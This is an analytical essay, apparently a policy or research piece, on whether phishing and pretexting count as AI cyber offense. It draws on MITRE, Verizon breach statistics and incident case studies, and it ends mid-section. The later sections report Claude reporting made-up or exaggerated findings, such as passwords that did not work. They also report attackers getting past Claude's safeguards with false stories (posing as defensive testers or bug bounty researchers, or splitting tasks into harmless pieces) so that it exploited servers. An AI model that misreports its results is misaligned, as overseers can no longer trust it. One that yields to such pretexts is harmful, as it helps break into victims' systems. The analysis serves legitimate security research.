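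Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, added more techniques that target or use AI systems, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The number of techniques for company networks and cloud services rose from 222 to 227. MITRE left Impersonation under Stealth in this first revision of the April arrangement.

### Does a listing prove too much?

MITRE lists phishing as something attackers do, but that alone doesn't put phishing in the cyber offense category. The catalogue also includes establishing online accounts, stealing money and acquiring internet domains, such as a web address one letter away from that of a supplier the attacker plans to impersonate. It even includes the use of ipconfig, a command that displays a computer's network settings. If a listing were enough, an AI system that explained how to check those settings would be displaying an offensive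 capability, and its developer would have 227 techniques to assess before release.

Strom and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, saying that the catalogue is not a checklist and that defenders shouldn't expect to cover all of it. If a company defending its own network needn't treat every entry as a danger, an AI developer has even less reason to. The catalogue is a convenient shared vocabulary, and the AI developer Anthropic has used it to classify misuse of its models, but a technique's inclusion doesn't show how worrying it is.

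A better argument is based on whether a step in an attack gets the attacker past whatever was keeping them out. In the help-desk story, the barriers were a password and a second login check, and the clerk removed both. In the server story, the software was supposed to refuse strangers, and the exploit made it accept one. Registering a look-alike domain gives the attacker a web address but no new access to the company's files.

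This test separates cases that MITRE's headings don't. A phone call that extracts a working password passes, even if MITRE would file it under Reconnaissance. So does a call that produces a reset, whether we file it under Stealth or Initial Access. A call that persuades an accounts clerk to approve a payment fails, although MITRE's description of Social Engineering covers it. MITRE also seems to see some value in treating fraud separately, since Arsen's *What is Phishing for Information?*, a page from a security vendor, refers to a second MITRE catalogue called the Fight Fraud Framework.

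However, a step's role in an attack can't be the only test for including it. MITRE's hardware additions also get an attacker past a barrier, as does joining the target's Wi-Fi from the car park, but an AI system can't do much about the attacker's need to be nearby. Supporters of inclusion therefore still need the narrower version of Premise 3. MITRE's catalogue helps them show that phishing is an established way in, but it doesn't record how hard each technique is, so it can't help them show that AI could make phishing easier.

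A strict opponent could also object that an AI system that writes a phishing email hasn't got past any defense. It has produced text, and MITRE classifies generating content as preparation. On this view, writing the email is more like registering a domain than deceiving a clerk.

But an AI system that writes code to attack a server has also only produced text, and MITRE classifies developing malicious code as preparation too. We still count writing exploits as cyber offense because the code will defeat the server's defenses. By the same reasoning, we should count writing the message that will deceive a clerk. The case for counting the domain name is weaker, because it mostly supports the deception and anybody can buy one in a few minutes without AI.

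The comparison with software exploits fails in one respect. Code that exploits a flaw in a login server is clearly meant to get into that server, but a convincing email from a supposed supplier could serve almost any purpose. MITRE lists the same written content as support for phishing, creating false accounts and financial theft. A tester who asks an AI system for a persuasive message and grades the prose will learn something about the system's usefulness to fraudsters in general, but not much about its usefulness for intrusions. To learn about intrusions, the tester has to set a goal for the message, such as getting a particular employee's login, and then check whether the message achieves it.

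## What breach statistics say about how attackers get in

Premise 2 of the argument for inclusion is that attackers commonly get in by deceiving people. MITRE's catalogue can't establish that, because MITRE records which methods attackers use but not how often they use them. For frequency, people usually turn to Verizon's annual report. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents at organizations in 145 countries between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches.

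In that edition, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in 19 years. This appears to support those who would exclude attacks on people from cyber offense. Within a month, two security companies replied that the ranking depends on how Verizon sorts its cases. They are partly right, although both sell protection against the kinds of attack they think the ranking understates.

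### How Verizon builds the count

Verizon draws its cases from its own paid investigations and from outside contributors. It normally includes an incident only if it has at least seven coded details, such as the type of attacker or the kind of damage, but it makes exceptions for confirmed breaches. It leaves out attacks on individuals that caused no loss to an organization, which excludes most consumer fraud.

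Verizon's figures on entry routes also exclude breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, since nobody had to break in. Verizon drops cases from a calculation when the relevant detail is unknown. The percentages for entry routes are shares of the roughly 20,000 breaches that remain.

"Known" turns out to be a low bar, however. Mistakes and insider misuse account for about 8 and 3 percent of all breaches, which explains nearly the whole drop from 22,600 to 20,000. Very few cases can have gone because nobody knew the route. Yet the four routes that Verizon names add up to only 66 percent. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, complains that a third of the picture is missing. (He works for Push Security, which sells software that detects attacks in the browser.)

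The missing third must include methods that Verizon identified but didn't chart, such as guessing passwords, and it probably also includes breaches where Verizon didn't know the method. Verizon's list of the most common actions in breaches has a large "other" category, which it describes as hacking and malware that it knows occurred but couldn't classify.

The figures for small and medium-sized businesses support the same conclusion. Exploitation, credential abuse and phishing together account for only 48 percent of their breaches, compared with 81 percent of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Small businesses make up about 96 percent of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knows, and Verizon now collects data on ransomware gangs' activity in bulk. A gang that announces a new victim has little reason to explain how it got in. Verizon's 9 percent figure for phishing among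 small businesses may therefore be low partly because nobody could tell how some of the attackers got in.

### The 2026 figures beside those for 2025

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | about 6%, but not yet a tracked route | 6% |
| "Human element" at any point | 60% | 62% |

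In the table, phishing and pretexting held their shares, while the share for logging in with someone else's password shrank. These figures don't support the claim on Verizon's web page that hackers are turning from deception to exploitation.

Verizon writes in one chapter that pretexting's share of breaches was the same as the year before, within statistical error, but in another that pretexting has seen a "substantial increase" as a way in. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) gives 6 percent for both years. Most likely, pretexting became more common in ransomware and extortion cases, as Verizon's summary states, but not much more common across all breaches.

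Supporters of inclusion should be most careful with the "human element", the largest number in the table. It measures unintentional human involvement of any kind, including sending a spreadsheet to the wrong address. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 edition, in which credential abuse appeared in 32 percent of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23 percent, errors in 14 percent and interaction with malware in 7 percent. These add up to more than 60 percent because one breach can involve several of them. Citing the 62 percent as the share of breaches that began with deception overstates that share by a factor of nearly three.

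Exploitation rose by 11 percentage points, and Verizon attributes much of the rise to slow repairs. Organizations completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38 percent. The median organization also had more listed flaws to fix, 16, up from 11.

But the sample changed as well. Verizon examined nearly twice as many breaches as the year before, partly by collecting data in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns. A single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims in a few weeks, and each victim counts as a separate breach. Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points or less, which accounts for random sampling error but not for a change in where the cases come from.

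### The same breaches, ranked differently

Verizon's new pretexting category includes some cases that would previously have counted as credential abuse, so the new ranking may partly result from the change in categories.

| Grouping | Result for the 2026 data |
|---|---|
| Every route separate | Exploitation 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Pretexting not tracked, as in 2025 | Exploitation 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse 16% |
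| Phishing and pretexting combined | Exploitation 31%, deception 22%, credential abuse 13% |
| Credential abuse added to deception | Deception and stolen logins 35%, exploitation 31% |

The 16 percent figure for credential abuse under the old rules is Verizon's own. The published figure fell by nine points, so the rule change accounts for three of those points, and credential abuse would have fallen by six under the old rules. The other three points of pretexting presumably came from the part of the data with no named route.

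Orlando uses the old rules to add phishing to credential abuse and gets 32 percent for "identity-related" entry. His addition is correct, but the one-point lead over exploitation is within the margin of error. His conclusion that this share is broadly stable is harder to accept, because the same sum for the 2025 edition is 38 percent, against 20 percent for exploitation. The lead shrank from 18 points to one.

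The combined figure for phishing and pretexting is the most useful one for the dispute about cyber offense, because it counts the breaches in which Verizon recorded an attacker deceiving a person to get in. Exploitation of vulnerabilities is nine percentage points more common than phishing and pretexting combined. Deception is the most common way in only if stolen logins also count as deception.

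Optery's *Social Engineering Looms Large* (2026) makes that further addition and gets 35 percent. Optery, which removes people's details from data brokers' websites, calls this an upper bound because some passwords are stolen without deception. It calculates that if three quarters of credential abuse began with deception, the total would be 31.75 percent, still just ahead. The break-even point is about 69 percent of credential abuse (nine of the 13 points). Nobody has measured the real proportion, so Optery's claim that social engineering "almost certainly" still dominates is stronger than its arithmetic supports.

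Deception's share may also be higher than 35 percent. The four named routes don't include Verizon's baiting category, which covers fake download pages and ClickFix, a trick that gets people to paste in a command and that MITRE lists under User Execution. Baiting probably falls in the missing third, in which case Optery's total leaves out some deception.

### What a stolen password can hide

A breach that began with phishing can be recorded as credential abuse. For example, an employee types her password into a fake login page in March. The thief sells it to a broker, and in June a ransomware gang buys it and logs in to her employer's network. In July, investigators find a login with a valid password from an unfamiliar address. That login is the first action they can establish, perhaps because she opened the fake page on her own laptop or because the company kept its email records for only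 30 days.

Phishing is only one possible source of such a password. Verizon also names infostealers, which are programs like Lumma Stealer that copy the passwords saved on a computer, and data exposed in earlier breaches. Attackers can also buy stolen logins. In the offers Verizon examined, access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700, and access through an administrator's account about $1,300.

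Verizon also compared ransomware victims with records of leaked passwords. About 27 percent had no recorded leak in the preceding year. Half of the rest had a leak in the 95 days before the gang named them. Orlando reports this as half of all ransomware victims and says it draws "a causal line" from credential theft to ransomware. The correct share of all victims is about 37 percent. The causal line is doubtful because small organizations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, or roughly one every 52 days, so many victims would have had one in the previous 95 days however the attackers got in.

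Some credential abuse involves no deception. In one case that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, handled in early 2026, the victim had accidentally published an access token on a public website, where the attackers found it. Other attackers guess passwords or find them in old leaks.

Attackers also often use stolen logins after they are inside. Verizon found credential abuse somewhere in 39 percent of breaches, three times the share in which it was the way in. Exploitation, by contrast, appeared in 32 percent of breaches and was the way in for 31 percent. Adding the 39 percent to the phishing figures to argue for inclusion would therefore mix initial access with later activity.

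The 22 percent figure is best read as a minimum for deception in this sample. The true figure is probably higher, by an unknown amount, but the case for including attacks on people in cyber offense doesn't depend on knowing how much higher.

### Other samples, other winners

The ranking also depends on whose breaches one counts. Verizon's own breakdown by region and type of organization varies a good deal:

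| | Exploitation | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 47% | 28% | 6% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 42% | 15% | 25% |
| Northern America | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Retail | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |

Verizon doesn't list pretexting separately in this breakdown. In finance, phishing is only two percentage points behind exploitation, so adding pretexting to phishing might well make deception the most common way in.

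Compared with Northern America, phishing's share is more than twice as high in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Verizon connects this with spying. Attackers linked to governments appear in 23 percent of breaches there, against 14 percent worldwide. Verizon also warns that regional figures depend on disclosure laws and where its contributors do business, so differences in reporting may explain the gap as much as differences in who falls for phishing emails.

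Phishing was the most common way attackers got in among the cases Cisco Talos's incident response team handled for clients in the first quarter of 2026. It accounted for more than a third of the cases where the team could determine the method, followed by the use of valid accounts at 24 percent and exploitation of software flaws at 18 percent. Phishing had also led in the first half of 2025. Attackers then found flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a system for sharing documents, and broke into servers so widely that exploitation reached 62 percent of Talos's cases. Exploitation's share fell steadily afterward, which Talos attributes to emergency fixes and better detection.

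Timing explains part of the disagreement with Verizon, whose data end in October 2025 and so include the SharePoint attacks but not the calmer months after them. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because Verizon's data also cover the months in early 2025 when Talos ranked phishing first.

The two also count different things. Verizon counts a breach only when disclosure of data is confirmed, and 48 percent of its breaches involve ransomware. Talos includes attacks that its team interrupted, and only 18 percent of its cases that quarter were heading toward ransomware. Public bodies and health care organizations each made up 24 percent of its clients, a disproportionate share.

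Talos's sample is also tiny, with an estimated five cases of phishing, four of valid accounts and three of exploited public-facing software. The published 24 and 18 percent match four and three cases out of 17. Two more compromised servers would have made exploitation as common as phishing. On the other hand, Talos lists three cases of "drive-by compromise", in which the attacker set up websites imitating the software company VMware and pushed them to the top of search results. These sites also deceived people, and counting those cases would bring deception to roughly half of the total, though the sample is too small for the exact fraction to be reliable.

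In IBM's 2025 study of breach costs, phishing was also the most common way in, ahead of compromised vendors and suppliers, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*. IBM counts a compromised supplier as a way in, whereas Verizon records third-party involvement separately. Verizon found such involvement in 48 percent of breaches, including many where it consisted of a flaw in a supplier's software. IBM's study might therefore attribute to suppliers some breaches that Verizon calls exploitation, which would lower exploitation's rank in IBM's study even if attackers did the same things.

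Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that attackers exploited identity weaknesses in 89 percent of the company's investigations. This figure doesn't measure how often attackers get in by deceiving people. An identity weakness can be an account with too many privileges, which matters at every stage of an attack and needn't involve fooling anyone.

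Orlando cites Microsoft as finding ClickFix at the start of 47 percent of the attacks it observed. Verizon gives 2.7 percent, but as a share of attacks blocked in the browser, not of breaches. Orlando suspects that many contributors never saw the web page that came before the malware, and so recorded only the malware. That is plausible, and the same problem arises when the origin of a stolen password is unknown.

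### Common routes and harmful ones

All these counts weight every breach equally. In Verizon's data, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, with estimated losses of £1.9 billion, counts once, as does a breach at a dental practice. A route that accounts for 6 percent of breaches could therefore account for much more or less than 6 percent of the damage.

According to AICPA & CIMA's summary of IBM's study, attacks by malicious insiders were less frequent than phishing but cost the most to resolve. Verizon's reason for adding pretexting also suggests that frequency and harm can differ. Pretexting's share had hardly changed, but it had started a significant number of high-profile ransomware breaches. That is a reason to take it more seriously than its 6 percent share implies, but measuring its harm would require losses broken down by entry route.

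Breach counts also leave out attacks that failed. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that an attack enters the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor had access to the case. Verizon separately analyzed about 3.7 billion email filter records and found that 80 percent of the blocked attacks were plain phishing. None of those emails appears among the breaches. So the 16 percent for phishing doesn't show how likely a phishing email is to work, or how many more would get through if they were better written.

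The counts also don't show what an attacker would have done if the chosen route had been closed. Verizon would record the help-desk call as pretexting, with no indication that the attacker's first choice had been exploitation. The counts therefore can't show how easily attackers would switch if AI safeguards blocked one method.

Verizon's phishing simulations provide slight evidence that attackers might move toward text messages and phone calls. Simulated attacks by text or phone fooled a median of about 2 percent of their targets, against 1.4 percent for email. This difference is the source of the widely repeated claim that attacks on mobile phones succeed 40 percent more often. Verizon compared only 35 text and phone campaigns with 8,395 email campaigns, and says it struggled to find companies running text and phone simulations.

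### What the counts can show about AI

Investigators can usually tell what a phishing email asked for and where it came from, but not whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The exceptions tend to involve evidence that is easier to trace than text. In early 2026, Cisco Talos documented the use of a specific AI tool in a phishing case for the first time. The attackers had made a fake login page with Softr, an AI-based service for building web applications. Talos believes others had been misusing Softr since 2023, which suggests that AI assistance can go unrecorded for years.

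Verizon assesses AI's effect on phishing indirectly, by comparing attackers' use of AI with phishing's share of breaches. The 2026 edition uses Anthropic's records of misuse, which show attackers seeking help with phishing. A year earlier, Verizon had reported that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organizations, though it may have helped with fraud against individuals, which Verizon's data don't cover.

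Opponents of inclusion can fairly cite phishing's flat share of breaches, but a flat share doesn't rule out growth in phishing. If there were 100 breaches one year and 200 the next, and phishing began 16 of the first and 32 of the second, phishing would have doubled while its share stayed at 16 percent. AI could have helped attackers with every method, or better defenses could have canceled its effect on phishing. Verizon's raw totals can't show whether phishing grew, because they rose largely through wider data collection. The flat share does count against the strong claim that by late 2025 AI had made phishing more common relative to other ways in.

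The rise in exploitation is no better as evidence of what AI can do. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI has helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that AI may already be behind some of the increase. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the breaches took place before the surge in AI-assisted research into software flaws, and offers slow patching as the likelier explanation. Data at least support that explanation, and exploitation had already been climbing, from 15 percent in the 2024 edition to 20 percent in the 2025 one.

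The strongest models of 2026 came out after the last breach in the data. TechTarget expects later editions to show even more exploitation because of one of them, Anthropic's Mythos. That would make sense if such models find flaws faster than companies can fix them. Later editions may also show that callers to help desks have become more convincing. The 2026 figures don't indicate which effect will be larger.

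### Does it matter which route is first?

Premise 2 is hardly affected, since it only requires deception to be common, and the 22 percent doesn't depend on where the stolen passwords came from. Supporters who also claimed that deception is the main way attackers get in have lost their best evidence. They can still rank it first only if they assume that most credential abuse began with a trick, or choose a sample, such as Talos's, in which phishing leads.

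The new ranking partly supports opponents' view, since it strengthens the case for testing whether AI systems can exploit software. But a larger share for one route is no reason to ignore another whose share hasn't fallen. Exploitation used to rank below stolen credentials, and that wasn't a good reason to stop treating software exploits as cyber offense. According to Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024), stolen credentials featured in nearly 38 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report, more than double the figure for exploitation.

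## Intrusions that began with a deceived person, and intrusions that did not

Reports on single attacks can show how much damage an intrusion did and what part AI played, which breach counts rarely do. Two recent attacks began with deceived employees. In 2025, callers persuaded staff at several companies to give them access to the companies' accounts on Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after a fake job interview. In two other attacks, AI models did much of the hacking, and nobody has reported a deceived employee. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The other was a breach of Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026.

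| | Way in | Recipient of the false story | Reported role of AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce customers | Phone calls from supposed IT support | Employees | None | Customer data, followed by ransom demands |
| Binance | Job interview with a harmful coding test | A software engineer | Attackers used Binance's own AI tool to reach two more computers | About $6.3 billion, with about $2.85 billion later frozen |
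| Espionage campaign | A software flaw, in the one entry described in detail | Claude, Anthropic's AI model | 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work | Data from a handful of about 30 targets |
| Mexican agencies | A software flaw, at least at the tax authority | Claude | Exploit code, commands and data analysis | Reportedly 195 million records |

### Entry through employees

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) is the main report on the Salesforce campaign, which Google attributes to a group it calls UNC6040. The callers posed as IT support and talked employees through approving a new application, often an altered copy of a Salesforce program for moving data in bulk. With that approval, the attackers could copy the company's customer records. In every case Google observed, they manipulated a user and exploited no flaw in Salesforce. The FBI dates the calls to October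 2024 and says the group commonly phoned companies' call centers with a story about connection problems.

By June 2025, around 20 companies had lost data, according to inlatesttech's *Fake IT support voice calls lead to cyber extortion* (2025). That month, the attackers also copied contact details for small and medium-sized businesses from Google. The ransom demands, which sometimes came months later, were for bitcoin within 72 hours and came from people who claimed to be ShinyHunters, a well-known hacking group. Google suspects that UNC6040 had a partner who handled the extortion.

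The attackers' technical ability varied. One attacker extracted only about 10 percent of a company's data before the defenders noticed and cut off access, while another ran small tests first and then took whole tables. Both had got in, which suggests that a convincing caller could gain access without being especially good at extracting data.

The Binance theft took longer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) relies on Binance's report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets (the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency) clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who his colleagues were.

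In September, a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a real job-hunting platform. Someone posing as a human resources officer interviewed the engineer and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, the interviewer told him to download an "assignment" to his work computer. It contained malicious code that his security software didn't recognize, and the code ran as he set up the assignment.

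On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one they had deceived in June. They found a token there that let them install software on the wallet system. On October 29, they used it to run a malicious script and within four minutes had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The transfers went on for nearly four hours, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

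The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record). North Korea denies the accusation.

Under Verizon's timing rule, the interview counts as pretexting because the attackers manipulated the engineer in a live conversation. It also fits Lockheed Martin's kill chain much better than the help-desk call does, because the attackers used it to deliver malicious code to a particular computer. The Salesforce calls followed the other pattern, in which the attackers needed only the employee's approval.

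### Entry through software

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and then directed Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands, to attack them.

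In the break-in Anthropic describes most fully, Claude scanned the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. After a human operator reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began mapping the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes. In later stages, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

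Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. It mostly used ordinary open-source security software.

Anthropic mentions no phishing of employees at the targets. This is good evidence that the entry it describes did not rely on phishing, but weaker evidence that the campaign as a whole involved none, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If the operators had also sent phishing emails written by hand, Anthropic might never have known.

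The Mexican case is less clear. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, investigated it and published a full technical report in April 2026. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarizes Gambit's finding that a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government organizations. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports the theft of 195 million citizen records and 150 gigabytes of data. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

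Two security companies that summarized Gambit's work, SOCRadar and CovertSwarm, disagree about how the attacker got in. SOCRadar writes that the attacker used Claude Code early on to write and refine exploit code until it ran on a live server at the tax authority. CovertSwarm writes that the attacker seems to have gained access before using any AI.

SOCRadar's account of the tax authority intrusion is more convincing than CovertSwarm's because it names the target and gives a sequence of events. CovertSwarm could still be right about some of the other eight organizations. Neither company mentions a deceived employee, and SC Media reports that the attacker used 20 security flaws that Claude identified. The case therefore belongs with technical exploitation, but it is not firm evidence that AI provided the initial access to every organization.

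### Would stopping the deception have stopped the attack?

In the Salesforce campaign, the callers had no other way in, so any employee who hung up would have ended that attempt. A company could also have blocked the callers by limiting which staff may connect new applications, as Google recommends, because an employee without that permission can't grant access even if they trust the caller. Neither measure would have stopped a second group, which the FBI says went after Salesforce records by a different route.

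At Binance, the September entry would have failed if the engineer had refused the assignment or run it on a machine with no connection to his employer. It is less clear whether the theft would have failed too. Binance caught the June infection in its first stage, but the attackers still got useful information and targeted a colleague. Binance also told reporters that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Attackers this persistent probably would not have given up after one failed interview.

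The interview also gave the attackers only one laptop, belonging to an engineer outside the wallet team. To reach the money, they still needed an AI tool that could access other people's machines and a token with broad powers over the wallet system. Better controls on either might have saved the money even after the deception had worked. This is the lesson Lockheed Martin drew about defending at many phases, and it means we can't attribute the whole $6.3 billion to a false job offer.

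Staff training would not have kept Claude out of the systems it entered through software flaws. Patching those flaws would have helped, especially in Mexico, where at least 20 vulnerabilities were unpatched, according to CovertSwarm.

### Whether the attackers needed AI

The security executive Ori Segal argues that in the Binance hack, AI was new only on the victim's side. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the tampered tool, the fake recruiter and the malicious file, and concludes, "None of it required a model." Segal has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls. But his main advice is to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, which doesn't require his product.

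He is very likely right that people could have done all this without help. According to the Straits Times, the researcher Michael Barnhart said experts and officials had warned for years about North Korean hackers holding fake interviews.

There is little evidence, though, on whether the attackers used AI, which is a separate question from whether they needed it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets. Binance called the shared social media account more advanced and deceptive than earlier approaches, but Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, notes that it is unclear whether the attackers made the photos and videos with AI.

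Even the form of the interviews is uncertain. Landymore writes that the second one took place over text, while Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes a video call with the supposed chief executive. Unlike a text interview, a video call would have required an accomplice on camera or a synthetic face.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He gave no details about this attack, and Binance, which has just lost $6.3 billion, has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

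The speed of the laundering is also weak evidence that an AI agent was involved. After the theft, the launderers made about 40,000 transactions and moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. According to Greig, Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by humans, not an AI agent.

Opponents of counting attacks on people as cyber offense can use Segal's point to argue that AI adds little if human con artists can already obtain $6.3 billion. But the same reasoning would exclude much of the technical exploitation in the other two cases. Skilled people were breaking into unpatched servers long before Claude existed, and the GTG-1002 operators relied mostly on software that anyone could download. Those cases were alarming because AI saved so much labor. A few minutes of human review replaced hours of work, and one person reportedly got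 into nine government organizations. The useful comparison is therefore how much labor AI saves a con artist, and neither the Salesforce reports nor the Binance reports contain a figure for that.

The pattern across the four cases gives opponents a better argument. In the cases where investigators documented AI doing the attackers' work, the known entries were through software. Nobody has documented AI doing the deceiving in the cases where attackers tricked employees, and Google's report on the Salesforce calls doesn't mention AI.

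Some of that pattern comes from differences in the available evidence. Anthropic had records of every request the spies made to Claude, and Gambit recovered material showing how the attacker in Mexico used both models. Nobody has published the Salesforce callers' notes or the fake recruiters' drafts, and Binance's chief executive said that its attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. An AI-written phone script would leave no trace on the victim's network. The pattern is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims that AI drove these deceptions, but only weak evidence that AI played no part. AI companies' own records of misuse are a better source of evidence because they cover many more attackers.

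### Very large losses and ordinary ones

The Binance case shows that a very large loss can begin with a deceived employee. Attacks on people are therefore not limited to petty fraud, and serious damage does not always require a software exploit.

People write about the Binance theft because it was so large, so it can't show how often this happens. Greig cites figures from Chainalysis, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, putting the average reported loss in a North Korean attack at $185 million in 2026. Binance lost more than 30 times as much. The size of the loss also depended on the business the engineer's employer was in. The same interview at a furniture company might have yielded only some customer addresses.

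The losses are also hard to compare. Binance's can be measured in money, and about 45 percent of it was in frozen accounts within a week. Copied taxpayer records can't be frozen, and Anthropic didn't estimate the value of what the spies took. So the four cases don't support a claim that one way in is more harmful than the other.

They also don't show what would have happened without AI. The GTG-1002 group was well funded and professionally run, so it could probably have continued with human hackers, though more slowly or against fewer targets. The lone attacker in Mexico may have depended on AI far more, since a single person would struggle to do all that work by hand, but Gambit's evidence doesn't show what the attacker could have done without the models.

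### False stories told to AI systems

Both attackers who relied on Claude had to lie to it first. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. In Mexico, the attacker presented the requests as part of a bug bounty, a program that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. According to SOCRadar, the attacker went from a refusal to a working attack in roughly 40 minutes. Anthropic later banned the accounts in both cases.

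Anthropic describes what the spies did to the model as "social engineering", in quotation marks. It resembles pretexting, because the spies invented an identity and a scenario to get help that Claude would otherwise have refused to give. The usual definition of pretexting excludes this case because it covers only lies told to a person, but that may only be because people wrote it before anyone could lie to software in ordinary language.

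What the attacker gained by lying matters more for the dispute. Suppose a burglar tells a locksmith that he has lost his keys, and the locksmith opens a stranger's front door. The household believed nothing false, and no advice about suspicious callers would have helped it. It needed a better lock, and the locksmith needed to ask for proof of address. Claude was in the locksmith's position. The attackers lied to get past Anthropic's safeguards and gain Claude's skilled help, and Claude then got past the target's defenses by exploiting software.

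Calling this pretexting would therefore confuse tests of whether an AI system can deceive people with tests of whether people can deceive the system into misusing its other abilities. A developer needs to know both, but only the first is relevant to whether phishing and pretexting belong in cyber offense. Supporters of inclusion shouldn't count GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach as further examples of attackers getting in by deceiving people.

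The answer changes when the AI system belongs to the victim and controls access to something. Binance's internal tool may have been such a case. Public accounts include only the detail that the attackers used it from the engineer's computer. They may have told it a false story, or it may have accepted their commands because they appeared to be a logged-in employee. Either way, they were already inside Binance, so this wasn't initial access.

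A clearer example is the help desk from the story of the two intrusions, with an AI agent answering the phone instead of the clerk. The caller tells the same lie, the agent resets the password, and the attacker gets the same login. It would be strange not to call this pretexting.

The example is awkward for those who want the category to cover only technical exploitation. The agent is software, and its tendency to accept the caller's claims is arguably a software flaw, so the call might qualify as technical exploitation. The same words, spoken for the same purpose, would then count as cyber offense if software answered the phone but not if a person did. Proponents of the narrower category could avoid that result by excluding deceived AI agents as well, but then the category would omit a way of breaking into software.

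## What AI companies' records of misuse show about phishing

Investigators at a breached company can rarely tell whether the attacker used AI, but the company that runs the AI model has a record of what the attacker asked for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that the attackers they rated most dangerous used Claude for spear phishing about as often as those they rated least dangerous.

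### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigations. For each account, Guru and colleagues summarized what the user had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of MITRE's catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 of them.

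They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the request, and access through a coding tool or the user's own software |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm |

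Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that an account can stand out even when one part is missing. For example, someone who uses Claude to write working malware but has no known victim could score zero under multiplication and up to 70 under addition. The drawback is that the score measures only how much an account should worry Anthropic, not whether an attack is likely to succeed.

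### How common phishing was

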